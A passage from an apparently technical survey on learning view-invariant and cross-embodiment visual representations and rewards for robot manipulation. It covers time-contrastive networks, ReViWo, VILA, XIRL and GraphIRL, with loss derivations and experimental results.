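Here $w$ stands for whatever changes over time and is visible to both cameras, such as the tilt of the bottle. The features in $b$ are also visible to both but stay the same throughout a recording, such as the colour of the cup. Those in $v$ depend on the camera, such as its angle and the background behind the table. If the cameras stand still, the anchor and the positive differ only in $v$, and the anchor and the negative only in $w$. The loss becomes

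$$L = \max\big(0,\; \|C\,\Delta v\|^2 + m - \|A\,\Delta w\|^2\big).$$

Training therefore shrinks $C$ and enlarges $A$. The embedding usually also loses details that only one camera can see, such as a label on the far side of the bottle, because they differ more between simultaneous frames than between neighbouring ones.

$B$ no longer appears in the loss, but the body belongs to $b$. Both cameras show the same hand, and it stays the same from one moment to the next, so the loss doesn't train the encoder to ignore the body. It doesn't train the encoder to keep the body either, because Sermanet and colleagues always took the negative from the same recording as the positive. Their embedding has only 32 numbers and may have little room for features that don't reduce the loss, so the encoder might still discard the body as a side effect.

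More common forms of contrastive learning, which trains on positive and negative pairs, would probably be worse in this respect. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that such training can recover the factors that two views share. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) adds that this training discards what is unique to one view. If the negatives come from the whole dataset, the body is one of the shared factors that help to tell recordings apart, so keeping it in the embedding helps to lower the training loss.

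Sermanet and colleagues hoped that bodies would line up anyway. They hypothesise that functionally similar things end up close together in the embedding because they share some function and appearance. A gripper tilting a bottle, for instance, has the tilt in common with a hand tilting a bottle. (Later methods such as XIRL build the comparison between bodies into the training.)

### Recognising the stages of pouring

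For their first test, Sermanet and colleagues filmed people pouring liquids with two phones, one showing the pourer's view and the other moving freely. The training set had 133 recordings of about five seconds each, totaling 11 minutes. The researchers started from a network trained to classify photos in the ImageNet collection.

To test alignment, they matched each frame of one video to the frame in another video with the nearest embedding. A person had marked four events in every video, such as the first moment liquid flows. These marks determined roughly where the matching frame should be. The alignment error is the nearest frame's distance from that position, as a share of the segment's length. They also checked whether the nearest frame agreed on five attributes, including whether the hand was touching the container and how far the container was tilted.

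| Embedding | Alignment error | Attribute error |
|---|---|---|
| Random frame | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet features | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Shuffle and learn | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| Triplets from one camera | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| Triplets from two cameras | 18.8% | 21.4% |

Shuffle and learn, an earlier method, trains a network to recognise whether frames are in the right order. The one-camera version of the triplet loss takes its positive frame from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and its negative frame from further away in time. This version aligns videos only slightly better than chance, although its attribute error is close to that of the two-camera version.

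The second camera helped mainly with hands and containers, cutting the error on hand contact from 12.6% to 7.8% and on container tilt from 41.2% to 34.8%. It did not help with liquid, although Sermanet and colleagues had given the amount of liquid as an example of what the loss would force the network to represent. With two cameras, the error was slightly higher on whether liquid was flowing (22.7% against 21.6%) and about the same on whether the receiving cup contained liquid. Both versions still learned something about liquid, since random frames were wrong almost half the time.

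### A robot that learned to pour from a human video

Next, they used the embedding as a reward. The instruction was a video of one person pouring, so each frame served as the goal image for one moment. Let $v_t$ be the embedding of the video's frame $t$, and $w_t$ that of the robot's camera image at the same step. The reward was

$$R(v_t, w_t) = -\alpha\,\|w_t - v_t\|^2 - \beta\sqrt{\gamma + \|w_t - v_t\|^2},$$

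with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and a small constant $\gamma$. The squared term is steep when the embeddings are far apart, which makes for large improvements early in training. Close to the target it flattens out and the square-root term takes over. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, for example, the slopes of the two terms are 4 and 1 at a distance of 2, but 0.2 and 0.95 at a distance of 0.1. Since the formula compares frames with the same number, the robot also has to keep pace with the person. A perfect pour that came two seconds late would score badly.

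A KUKA arm with seven joints started with random movements. The person in the video poured liquid, while the robot poured orange beads. After every attempt, the researchers weighed the beads in the receiving container. The arm consistently poured most of the beads after 10 rounds of 10 attempts, or after 20 rounds with a different human video. The robot failed when the reward came from the one-camera embedding or shuffle and learn, even though those networks had trained on the same recordings. The gap in performance was much wider than in the alignment test.

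Training the embedding took about an hour of multi-camera video. A third showed people pouring, another third showed people moving cups, tipping them over or spilling, and the rest showed robot arms handling cups. Sermanet and colleagues found the robot clips important for registering the similarities between human and robot pouring, though the robot didn't have to pour successfully in them. The need for robot clips fits the analysis of the loss, since nothing in the loss relates a gripper to a hand. Someone who buys a new robot may therefore have to film its arm from several angles first.

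The result doesn't prove that the embedding ignored the body. The reward only has to rise as the robot's pouring becomes more like the person's, and it can do that even if the hand and gripper always stay some distance apart in the embedding. In planning terms, the residual distance could be well above zero.

A simulated arm also learned to move plates from one dish rack to another in 10 rounds of 10 attempts. A person in virtual reality demonstrated the task by steering a free-floating gripper, so the two bodies looked more alike than in the pouring task.

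### Copying a person's pose

The pose experiments test the match between bodies more directly. Sermanet and colleagues used a Fetch robot, which has an arm and a torso that slides up and down. They trained a time-contrastive embedding on about two hours of video of people and three hours of video of the robot moving at random. Then they trained a small decoder to read the robot's eight joint positions from the embeddings of pictures of it, and fed pictures of people through the same encoder and decoder. If a person and the robot in similar poses have similar embeddings, the decoded joint positions make the robot copy the person.

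To score this, they had people imitate the robot and took the robot's actual joint positions as the correct answer. The errors are percentages of each joint's range.

| Training signals | Joint error |
|---|---|
| None (random joint positions) | 42.4% |
| Robot's own pictures | 38.8% |
| Human pictures with joint labels | 33.4% |
| Robot's own pictures and human labels | 33.0% |
| Time-contrastive and robot's own pictures | 32.1% |
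| Time-contrastive and human labels | 29.7% |
| All three | 29.5% |

A decoder trained only on pictures of the robot barely beats chance on people. Adding the time-contrastive training lowers the error to 32.1%, slightly below that of a network trained on human labels. No training pair in that condition linked a person to the robot, so this is the best evidence for the hypothesis that similar bodies align. However, the people in the training videos were imitating the robot, which gave both bodies a similar range of poses and may have made alignment easier.

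The errors are high throughout, partly because perfect imitation is impossible for such different bodies and people imitate the robot in different ways. Without human labels, the robot did worse than random on the joint that swings the shoulder sideways. In other cases the match was surprisingly good. When a person crouched, the robot, which has no knees, lowered its torso along the sliding joint, even though no one had specified that these movements correspond.

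The three training cameras stood at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. With cameras at 30, 90 and 150 degrees, the error of the model trained on all three signals rose but stayed below that of the model trained on human labels alone.

In their appendix on limitations, Sermanet and colleagues note that multi-camera video is much scarcer than ordinary video, and suggest that robots could record it themselves, for example with stereo cameras. They also trained a separate network for every task. One embedding could in principle cover many tasks, but they expect that to take much more data. Needing a separate network for each task may be the more serious limitation for goal images, since a goal image is meant to give a robot a new task without new training.

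Another objection, made in *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), is that these methods assume the viewpoints have similar characteristics or need several cameras for learning both the representation and the behaviour. Images from a camera on the robot's wrist and one across the room have little in common, and the triplet loss favours only what they have in common.

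### Separating the camera from the scene

An encoder can also store information about the camera separately instead of deleting it. *Learning View-Invariant World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called ReViWo. It has a content encoder $S$ for the state of the scene, a view encoder $V$ for the camera, and a decoder that generates an image from the two embeddings.

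For example, the content encoder receives a picture of a half-open drawer from camera 1, and the view encoder a picture of the closed drawer from camera 2. The decoder then has to draw the half-open drawer from camera 2. In symbols, with $x_i^j$ for state $i$ seen from camera $j$, the main loss is

$$-\log p\big(x_i^{n} \mid S(x_i^{j}),\, V(x_m^{n})\big).$$

The drawer's position has to come through $S$, because the view encoder's picture shows the drawer in a different position. But this loss alone would not stop $S$ from also carrying details of camera 1 that the decoder ignores. A contrastive term therefore pulls together the content embeddings of the same state and separates those of different states. It likewise groups view embeddings by camera.

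The training images need labels showing which ones come from the same camera, which is easy when the cameras are fixed. Pang and colleagues also added recordings without these labels from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. For these recordings, both encoders receive the same state, and the view encoder could solve the task by copying the whole picture, so they gave these examples a different weight in the loss.

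They then trained a world model to predict the next content embedding, and trained a policy inside that model by reinforcement learning. The comparison system, COMBO, used the same reinforcement learning method with an ordinary image autoencoder. The table shows success rates on three simulated tasks with the camera in its usual place, moved 10 degrees around the scene, or shaking.

| Task and method | Usual camera | Moved 10° | Shaking |
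|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door, ReViWo | 91.1% | 42.2% | 19.4% |
| Open a door, COMBO | 23.3% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Open a drawer, ReViWo | 92.8% | 55.0% | 37.8% |
| Open a drawer, COMBO | 94.4% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Close a window, ReViWo | 98.9% | 71.7% | 23.3% |
| Close a window, COMBO | 98.9% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

ReViWo is far more robust, but it still loses 27% to 54% of its successes, depending on the task, when the camera moves 10 degrees. Its encoder had trained on 20 cameras, at least one of them within three degrees of the moved camera. The content embedding was therefore not fully invariant even close to familiar viewpoints. The masked-autoencoder method from *Multi-View Masked World Models* had a higher success rate on the window after the move, 87.8%, but never opened the drawer.

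The unlabelled recordings showed a different task, routing cables, but they still raised success after the 10-degree move from 22.8% to 42.2% on the door and from 30.6% to 55.0% on the drawer.

On a real ALOHA robot, Pang and colleagues combined the content encoder with imitation learning and had the robot put a bottle on a plate. When they moved two outside cameras by 15 degrees both sideways and vertically, success fell from 6 in 10 trials to 5 in 10. ACT, a standard imitation policy, fell from 6 to 0. Both systems also had a camera on the gripper.

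Splitting the image this way would suit goal photos taken by another camera, because the planner could compute the latent distance from the content embeddings alone. Pang and colleagues trained their policies on rewards or demonstrations and didn't test this. The split would not help when the goal photo shows a human hand, because the hand is part of the state and the training puts it in the content embedding.

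*ManiVID-3D* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) learns view-invariant features from three-dimensional input. It reports a success rate 40.6% higher than earlier methods when the viewpoint changes, across 10 simulated and 5 real tasks.

### Making movements invariant instead of scenes

*Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (Jeong, Chun and Kim, 2026) argues that a robot needs an invariant embedding of what changes in a scene, not of the whole scene. Its system, VILA, learns latent actions, which are codes for the change between two observations. One network produces the code from the embeddings of two frames taken by the same camera, up to ten steps apart. Another has to predict the later embedding from the earlier one and the code.

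To make the codes invariant, VILA uses the robot's recorded commands. Let $U_i$ be the sequence of $k$ commands in clip $i$, each with $D$ numbers. The training compares clips with

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\|U_i - U_j\|^2}{kD}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\beta}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{-d_{i\ell}/\beta}},$$

and pulls the codes of clips $i$ and $j$ together with strength $w_{ij}$. With their setting of $\beta = 0.001$, a pair whose commands typically differ by 0.03 gets about 40% of the weight of an identical pair, and a pair that differs by 0.1 gets practically none. A further loss term makes the overall pattern of similarities between codes match the pattern between commands.

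Unlike a time-contrastive network, VILA can match clips from different moments if the robot makes the same movement in both. But it needs recorded commands, which a video of a person doesn't have.

Jeong and colleagues tested VILA on five simulated tasks filmed from 25 cameras, spread over 180 degrees horizontally and 30 degrees vertically. They trained on 10 cameras and tested on the other 15. "Vanilla" is the same kind of policy with an ordinary ImageNet encoder. Both encoders kept training along with the policy.

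| Task | VILA, trained cameras | VILA, new cameras | Vanilla, trained cameras | Vanilla, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 99.5% | 94.7% | 97.0% | 77.0% |
| Place a square nut | 69.0% | 19.8% | 57.0% | 8.7% |
| Stack three blocks | 69.0% | 53.7% | 64.0% | 23.7% |
| Load a coffee machine | 63.0% | 12.7% | 63.0% | 0.4% |
| Put away a mug | 56.8% | 27.9% | 55.5% | 9.7% |

VILA's advantage is mostly at new viewpoints, as expected if the gain comes from invariance. Precise tasks still suffer badly from the change of viewpoint. VILA loses four fifths of its successes on the coffee machine task, and when Jeong and colleagues put the camera outside the range of the grid, every method failed that task completely. With the camera there, VILA still lifted a block in 93.1% of trials, compared with 28.1% for Vanilla.

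Jeong and colleagues also tested ReViWo. With new cameras, it lifted the block in 38% of trials and almost never completed the other tasks. It mostly failed with the trained cameras too, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of viewpoint. To match the other methods, Jeong and colleagues gave ReViWo 64 × 64 images and an embedding of 128 numbers, whereas Pang and colleagues used 128 × 128 images and a separate code for each of 64 patches.

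In further tests on the lifting task, the researchers removed parts of the training. Without any invariance term, the success rate from new cameras was 79.5%. Pulling together only the codes of the same movement seen from different cameras raised it to 90.0%. This technique is close to the original time-contrastive idea, applied to changes instead of scenes. Also using the recorded commands to match other clips raised the rate to 91.7%, and the full method reached 94.7%.

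On a real SO-ARM101, a small low-cost arm, VILA succeeded in 63% of pick-and-place trials and 85% of drawer trials from new viewpoints, compared with 3% and 0% for Vanilla. Jeong and colleagues filmed the demonstrations with one camera and generated the additional training views with an image model called ZeroNVS. They acknowledge that part of the robustness may come from ZeroNVS.

They also measured how well the embeddings mix the cameras, using the entropy of the cameras that an embedding's 50 nearest neighbours came from. An even mixture of all 25 cameras would give an entropy of 3.22. After training on the lifting task, the entropy for new cameras was 2.55, equivalent to an even mixture of about 13 cameras. The ordinary encoder's entropy was 2.12, or about 8 cameras.

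Latent actions are awkward to use in a planner that is given a goal photo. A latent action encodes the change between two frames from the same camera, but a phone photo of the finished task has no earlier frame to pair with it. The user could also take a photo before the task, but the change between the two would span the whole task instead of ten steps.

### What invariance costs a planner

An encoder can become invariant to the camera's angle in two ways. It can use cues in the image to convert everything into positions relative to the robot's base, or it can discard whatever depends on the angle, including where things are, and keep only facts like "the cup is half full". The triplet loss permits both as long as neighbouring moments remain distinguishable, but a planner needs the positions to move a gripper 5 cm to the left.

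With the conversion, an invariant embedding could correct the direction error as well as the view mismatch. If the embedding gives the gripper's position relative to the base as $p_b$, a V-JEPA 2-AC command $\Delta p_b$ moves it to $p_b + \Delta p_b$ regardless of the camera. The predictor would no longer have to infer the camera's angle, and having to do so is probably why it performed worse when trained on a mix of two cameras. But a system that expresses its commands relative to the camera, as CamVLA does, needs the rotation $R$ to convert them, and a fully invariant embedding doesn't contain $R$.

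The encoder also needs a way to determine the camera angle. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that policies often infer it from the static background. In their simulations, policies did worse when the robot's position on the table and the table's position on the floor varied, because the background no longer indicated the angle.

They solve this by giving the policy the camera's position. For each pixel, the network receives six numbers that describe the line of sight through it: a direction $d$ and the cross product $p \times d$, where $p$ is any point on the line. Success at lifting a block rose from 33.6% to 60.6% with ACT and from 29.1% to 51.1% with Diffusion Policy. Without this information, a policy needed several times as many training cameras to do equally well. But when Jeong and colleagues ran the same method, it reached only 46% on new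 views of the lifting task and 0% on the other tasks, so giving a policy the camera's position is not enough to make it robust.

A phone photo makes the problem harder because it may show a cup on a shelf and no robot. An encoder cannot recover the cup's position relative to the robot's base from such a photo unless it recognises the surroundings. An invariant embedding could at best keep relations between objects, such as the cup standing on the shelf. This may be all the user cares about, but the planner then has to get the shelf's position from its own view.

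Another cost arises when training forces a predictor to agree across cameras although its targets differ. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, work this out for models that predict future images and robot actions together. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the correct predictions for two cameras and $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ the model's. Training minimises

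$$\frac{\|\hat y_1 - y_1\|^2 + \|\hat y_2 - y_2\|^2}{2} + \lambda\,\|\hat y_1 - \hat y_2\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivatives to zero and subtracting gives

$$\hat y_1 - \hat y_2 = \frac{y_1 - y_2}{1 + 4\lambda} .$$

With $\lambda = 2$, only a ninth of the difference remains. If the cup's correct horizontal position were pixel 40 in one view and pixel 130 in the other, the model would predict 80 and 90. In a small network trained to convergence, Huang and colleagues measured a remaining fraction of 0.116, close to the predicted 0.111. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the fraction fell to 0.18 after a short training run, and the predicted images blurred into an average of the two views.

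Some latent planners, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, use a frozen encoder whose embeddings depend on the camera. Forcing their predictors to give the same output for every camera would pull the predictions away from the embeddings they are supposed to match. An encoder that is invariant to the camera avoids this conflict because the target embeddings $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equal.

Huang and colleagues instead require agreement only on outputs that shouldn't depend on the camera, chiefly the actions, expressed relative to the robot's base. In simulation, their model succeeded 76.0% of the time from cameras turned further than any in training, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on the same images without the agreement term. There was no gain at angles between those used in training. Results also varied by task, with success rising 40.8 points on tasks that test spatial arrangement but falling 11.6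 points on tasks that test handling different objects. They attribute this to agreement helping the robot work out where to move its gripper but not how to grasp. A related study, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), found that success from the normal camera fell when the training pairs covered only part of the range of viewpoints.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues also cast doubt on many published results for camera robustness. When they blacked out the outside camera of a policy that also had a wrist camera, it still solved 66.6% of tasks, compared with 80.5% normally. When they blacked out the wrist camera instead, it solved 0.2%. A good score may therefore depend mostly on the wrist camera and be weak evidence that the policy can handle a new outside view. ReViWo's real-robot test included a gripper camera, though ACT had the same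 one and still failed.

Several recent systems keep information about the view alongside a shared representation. *seq-JEPA* (Ghaemi and colleagues, 2025) trains one representation that ignores specified changes to the image and a separate one that tracks them. *MVG-WAM* (2026) combines a global state shared by all cameras with geometry for each view, and succeeded in 91.3% of 150 trials on a real robot. *ViewDreamer* (Mao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) generates each camera's future images separately and passes information between views through a small set of shared codes, so the number of cameras can vary.

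*Cross-View World Models* (Sharma, Hogervorst and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on game recordings to predict how an action will look from a different viewpoint. An agent can then plan on a bird's-eye view while acting from its own. A robot given a goal photo could use such a model to predict how each action would look from the phone's position and compare that prediction with the photo. The two images would share a viewpoint, so the encoder would not have to be invariant to viewpoint.

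## Learning task progress from several bodies

A time-contrastive network learns from two cameras that film the same action, so both frames of a positive pair show the same body. A hand and a gripper have to perform the action separately, and they work at different speeds, so the hundredth frames of their videos may show different stages of the task. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to train an encoder without knowing which frames match.

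XIRL stands for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, where inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from demonstrations. It learns an embedding that tracks task progress from videos of several bodies doing the same task, then rewards a new body for approaching the finished state. It needs no frame labels or recorded motor commands.

### Going to another video and back

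The training signal is temporal cycle-consistency, which Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* to align videos of the same action. The method takes a frame from one video, finds the frame with the nearest embedding in a second video, and then finds that frame's nearest neighbour in the first. If the embedding tracks the stage of the task, the second search returns the original frame.

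Choosing a single nearest frame is all-or-nothing and gives training no gradient to follow, so the method uses a weighted average instead, called a soft nearest neighbour. Let $u_1, \dots, u_N$ be the embeddings of one video and $v_1, \dots, v_M$ those of another. Starting from frame $t$ of the first,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\|u_t - v_k\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|u_t - v_j\|^2}}, \qquad \tilde v = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k .$$

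The way back gives every frame of the first video a probability $\beta_k$, and these yield an expected landing place $\mu$:

$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-\|\tilde v - u_k\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|\tilde v - u_j\|^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_k \beta_k\, k, \qquad L = (\mu - t)^2 .$$

The loss $L$ is the squared number of frames by which the trip misses its starting point. (The original version also divides the error by the variance of $\beta$ and penalises a wide spread.)

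Suppose one three-frame video shows a gripper pushing objects into a goal zone, and another shows a long stick doing the same task. The stick pushes everything in one sweep, while the gripper goes back for more objects halfway through. The table gives two possible embeddings, each a single number per frame.

| Embedding and video | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done, gripper | 0 | 2 | 4 |
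| Share of work done, stick | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Position of the body, gripper | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Position of the body, stick | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With the first embedding, comparing the gripper's second frame with the stick's three frames gives them weights of 0.119, 0.879 and 0.002, so the soft nearest neighbour is 2.27. Matching that value back to the gripper's frames gives them probabilities of 0.006, 0.944 and 0.050. The expected frame is 2.04, close to the starting frame, so the loss is only 0.002.

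With the second embedding, the gripper's second frame matches the stick's first, because both bodies are at the bottom of the arena. When the stick's first frame is matched back to the gripper's video, the gripper's first and second frames are equally likely. The average result is frame 1.5 rather than 2, which gives a loss of 0.25, so training moves the encoder away from embeddings like this one.

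### What the loss does to the body

Position hurts in this example because it changes over time in a different way for each body. Progress helps because it changes in the same way for both. The appearance of the body is another matter, since a gripper looks like a gripper from the first frame to the last. Say the embedding has one part for progress, with values $p_t$ in the gripper's video and $q_k$ in the stick's, and a separate part for the body, with fixed values $b_G$ and $b_S$. Then

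$$\|u_t - v_k\|^2 = (p_t - q_k)^2 + (b_G - b_S)^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every $k$, so it cancels out of both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The loss therefore has the same value whether the two bodies lie close together in the embedding or far apart.

So the loss, like the triplet loss, doesn't force the encoder to discard information about the body. Its advantage is that it forces the encoder to represent progress the same way for every body. If the encoder measured the stick's progress by its tilt and the gripper's by how far its fingers had closed, most trips would end at the wrong frame. The encoder may still discard the body's appearance as a side effect, because the embedding is so small (again 32 numbers).

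The method assumes that the videos show the same task and pass through comparable stages, possibly at different speeds. Zakka and colleagues give an example in which the stages don't fully match. A human hand putting five pens in a cup will probably scoop them all up at once, while a two-finger gripper moves them one by one. The gripper's video then contains frames with two pens in the cup and three on the table, and the hand's video has no corresponding frames. The method also assumes that every demonstration succeeds, because it treats the last frame of each video as a picture of the finished task.

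### An average of finished tasks

After training, XIRL freezes the encoder $\phi$ and averages the embeddings of the last frames of all $N$ videos. This average is the goal $g$, and the reward is the negative squared distance to it:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_i^{\text{last}}), \qquad r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s) - g\|^2 .$$

The constant $\kappa$, the average distance between the videos' first frames and the goal, keeps the rewards in a workable range. In the pouring experiment by Sermanet and colleagues, the robot had to keep pace with the person in the video. With this reward, a slow body's only disadvantage is that it collects the higher rewards later.

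Averaging can produce a goal that no body can reach. Suppose one body always has the value +1 on some body feature and another always has −1. Their mean is 0, which neither can reach. If the task starts 2 units of progress away from completion, the squared distance to the goal for both bodies falls from 4 + 1 = 5 at the start to 1 at completion, and can't fall further. For a new body with the value +3, it falls from 4 + 9 = 13 to 9, so by this measure the new body is further from the goal after completing the task than the other two were before starting.

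This may not harm reinforcement learning. The distance falls by 4 in every case, and a fixed penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best if all attempts last the same time. But a success detector with a threshold set on the first two bodies would never register success for the third. If the new body can change the feature, say by closing its fingers to look more like a stick, it can also earn reward without moving any objects.

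The average is also a poor substitute for a user's goal image because it represents one standard ending. Someone who wants the objects in a different zone needs a new set of videos and a new encoder. One could replace $g$ with the embedding of the user's own photo, but the encoder would still capture only the stages of the task it was trained on.

### Four bodies sweeping

To test the method, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent seen from above pushes three objects into a marked zone. The agent is a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can sweep up all three objects at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. Each body has 1,000 successful demonstrations, recorded from a policy trained on the true reward. On average, the demonstrations last 48 steps for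 the long stick, 60 for the medium stick, 82 for the short stick and 111 for the gripper.

In the main experiment, the encoder was trained on three bodies, and the fourth learned the task from the resulting reward. All four bodies, when held out, learned faster with XIRL's reward than with the alternatives. XIRL's reward also matched or beat the environment's true reward, which changes only when an object enters or leaves the zone and so gives an agent no credit for approaching an object.

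The alternatives to XIRL included a classifier trained to recognise final frames, an older method that matches frames by time, and a single-view time-contrastive network, the weaker version that had failed to teach a robot to pour. X-MAGICAL has only one overhead view, which ruled out the two-camera version. XIRL's lead shows the value of comparing videos with each other, but not how XIRL would do against a network trained on synchronised cameras. SimCLR, an ordinary contrastive method, did poorly when trained on the same demonstrations.

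The test is easier than it sounds for two reasons. The policies received the positions of the agent and the objects as numbers, and only the reward came from images. Also, whenever a stick was the held-out body, the training set included two other sticks. The gripper was the only held-out body whose shape differed from that of every body in the training set.

### From human videos to a simulated arm

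Zakka and colleagues also trained the encoder solely on an existing set of videos of people pushing an object to a target, then used its reward to teach a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck. The arm learned with less practice than it did with the environment's sparse reward or with RLV, an earlier method that requires a person to pair human and robot frames.

This evidence is weaker than that from the sweeping task. The figures for RLV came from its original publication, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm. Zakka and colleagues suggest that the people in these videos had been trying to move like the robot, which would have reduced the difference between their motion and the robot's. The arm may also have received the environment's own reward in addition to the learned one, because *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues,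 2022) lists XIRL among the methods that used the environment's reward.

X-REAL covers more varied bodies. It is a collection of 93 real videos in which people move five pens into one cup and then into another. They do this in nine variants, including with bare hands, ski gloves, tweezers, kitchen tongs and a lobster costume. The average duration ranges from 11 seconds with a five-fingered hand to 38 seconds with a pair of clamps. On a failed attempt that left the pens in the first cup, XIRL's reward ended at about half the value it reached on a successful one. But Zakka and colleagues did not train any robot with this reward, and they did not test XIRL on a real robot.

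### Objects in place of images

Kumar and colleagues did, as a baseline for their own method, GraphIRL. They had noticed that XIRL gets much worse when the videos look different from the place where the robot learns. GraphIRL therefore discards the images before the encoder sees them. A standard detector draws a box around every object and around the hand, and each box becomes a short list of numbers:

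$$o_j = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, d_1, \dots, d_m),$$

where the first four are the box's corners and the rest are distances between the centres of the objects. One small network processes each object by itself and another processes every pair. The average of the results is the embedding of the frame. The cycle-consistency loss and the distance to an averaged goal are the same as in XIRL.

This removes most of what could distinguish the bodies. A hand and a gripper both become rectangles, and the fingers, skin and table disappear. The list also loses anything else a box can't express. For example, GraphIRL would have trouble with pouring, because a full cup has the same outline as an empty one.

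In one experiment on X-MAGICAL, the training videos had the standard look, but the held-out body learned in an arena with randomised appearance. The gripper succeeded in 58% of trials with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL, and the long stick in 99% and 56%. When the videos had randomised appearance and the arena had the standard look, GraphIRL did better than XIRL on three of the four bodies.

For the robot tests, Kumar and colleagues collected 162 to 256 human videos per task, with varied objects and targets, except for pushing, where they used 198 existing videos. They trained a policy for each task on a simulated xArm, then ran it 15 times on the real arm.

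| Task on the real arm | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Push a cube to a target | 27% | 60% | 47% |
| Put a peg in a box | 6% | 53% | 60% |

GraphIRL and the hand-written reward perform about equally, differing by only one or two trials per task. GraphIRL does much better than XIRL, which gave low rewards even to successful runs. Kumar and colleagues attribute those low rewards to the visual difference between the human videos and the simulation. However, all the training videos showed human hands, so XIRL could not learn by comparing different kinds of bodies, which is the main idea behind the method. GraphIRL's task was also easier than it would be in a real kitchen, because during training its boxes came from the simulator's exact object positions.

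### When some demonstrations fail

Videos of people include some failed attempts, and a robot's recordings include many. Failed videos can harm XIRL by pulling the averaged goal away from the finished state and by making the loss align endings that don't correspond. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested this in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*.

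The researchers added random actions to trained X-MAGICAL policies until they had equal numbers of runs that ended with zero, one, two and three objects in the zone. The final frames had 1.5 objects in place on average, so a goal averaged from them would represent a half-finished task. To isolate the other problem, they computed the goal only from states known to be successful. XIRL still failed with the medium stick, the held-out body, which hardly got a single object near the zone. With the same number of successful demonstrations, it had reliably delivered all three.

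The cause must therefore lie mainly in the embedding. When a successful video and a failed one go through the cycle together, the loss is lower when the embeddings of their last frames match, since both come at the end. Mattson and colleagues plotted the learned reward over a failed run and found that it still rose sharply towards the end.

They then tried to fix the method by adding information about how good each run was. In X-RLHF, a network learns the reward directly from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of runs. XIRL-Buckets sorts the 600 training runs into groups of similar quality and applies the cycle-consistency loss only within each group. XTriplets learns an embedding from rankings of three runs at a time. The table shows how often each reward correctly ranked two unseen runs of the medium stick, and how well the stick learned from that reward.

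| Reward | Pairs in the right order | What the medium stick learned |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful runs only | 84% | Delivers all three objects |
| XIRL, mixed runs | 75% | Almost nothing |
| Classifier of final frames | 76% | Little |
| XTriplets | 67% | Little |
| XIRL-Buckets | 71% | Much better, but short of XIRL on successes |
| X-RLHF | 85% | Slightly better than XIRL-Buckets |

The middle column does not reliably predict the last one. XIRL trained on mixed runs ranks them better than XIRL-Buckets does, but the stick learns far less from its reward. Mattson and colleagues suggest that a reward can rank most runs correctly and still be wrong in a small region that the learner has to pass through. X-RLHF has a different weakness. Its reward rises when objects enter the zone and stays flat in between, and the stick learned to push in as many as it could at once and leave the rest.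 All the quality labels came from the simulator's true reward, so the study does not show how well the repairs would work if human raters made mistakes.

An encoder trained only on successful videos can also do well just by estimating how much time has passed, because progress in those videos nearly always increases with time. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks and recommends testing on failures, reversals and pauses.

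### Ways of doing a task

A reward learned from perfect demonstrations can still miss a user's preferences. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) added preferences to the sweeping task. In one version the user wants the agent and the objects to stay out of a forbidden area, and in the other the objects should travel together. A cycle-consistency reward trained on 500 demonstrations gave high scores to runs that ignored these preferences. This is to be expected, because the loss keeps whatever marks the stage of the task, and staying out of an area doesn't mark any stage. A reward trained on a simulated user's rankings of 150 sets of three videos did follow the preferences, and it carried over to a body that wasn't in the videos. XTriplets, which did badly on mixed runs, was based on the same idea but used a plain distance. Tian and colleagues instead compared whole videos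 by optimal transport, which matches up two sets of frames so that the total difference between them is as small as possible.

The order of events can matter too. XIRL's reward depends only on the current frame, so it doesn't reflect whether the robot did the steps in the right order. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a running score instead. To score the tenth frame of the demonstration, for instance, the method multiplies the robot's score for the first nine by how closely its current view matches the tenth, and keeps the best result so far. A robot that skips a step therefore keeps a low score for all later ones. On simulated tasks with badly timed demonstrations, this raised the average return from 0.11 to 0.50, where 1 is the expert's level. The comparison was with other ways of matching frames, not with XIRL.

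### Cycle-consistency on a real robot

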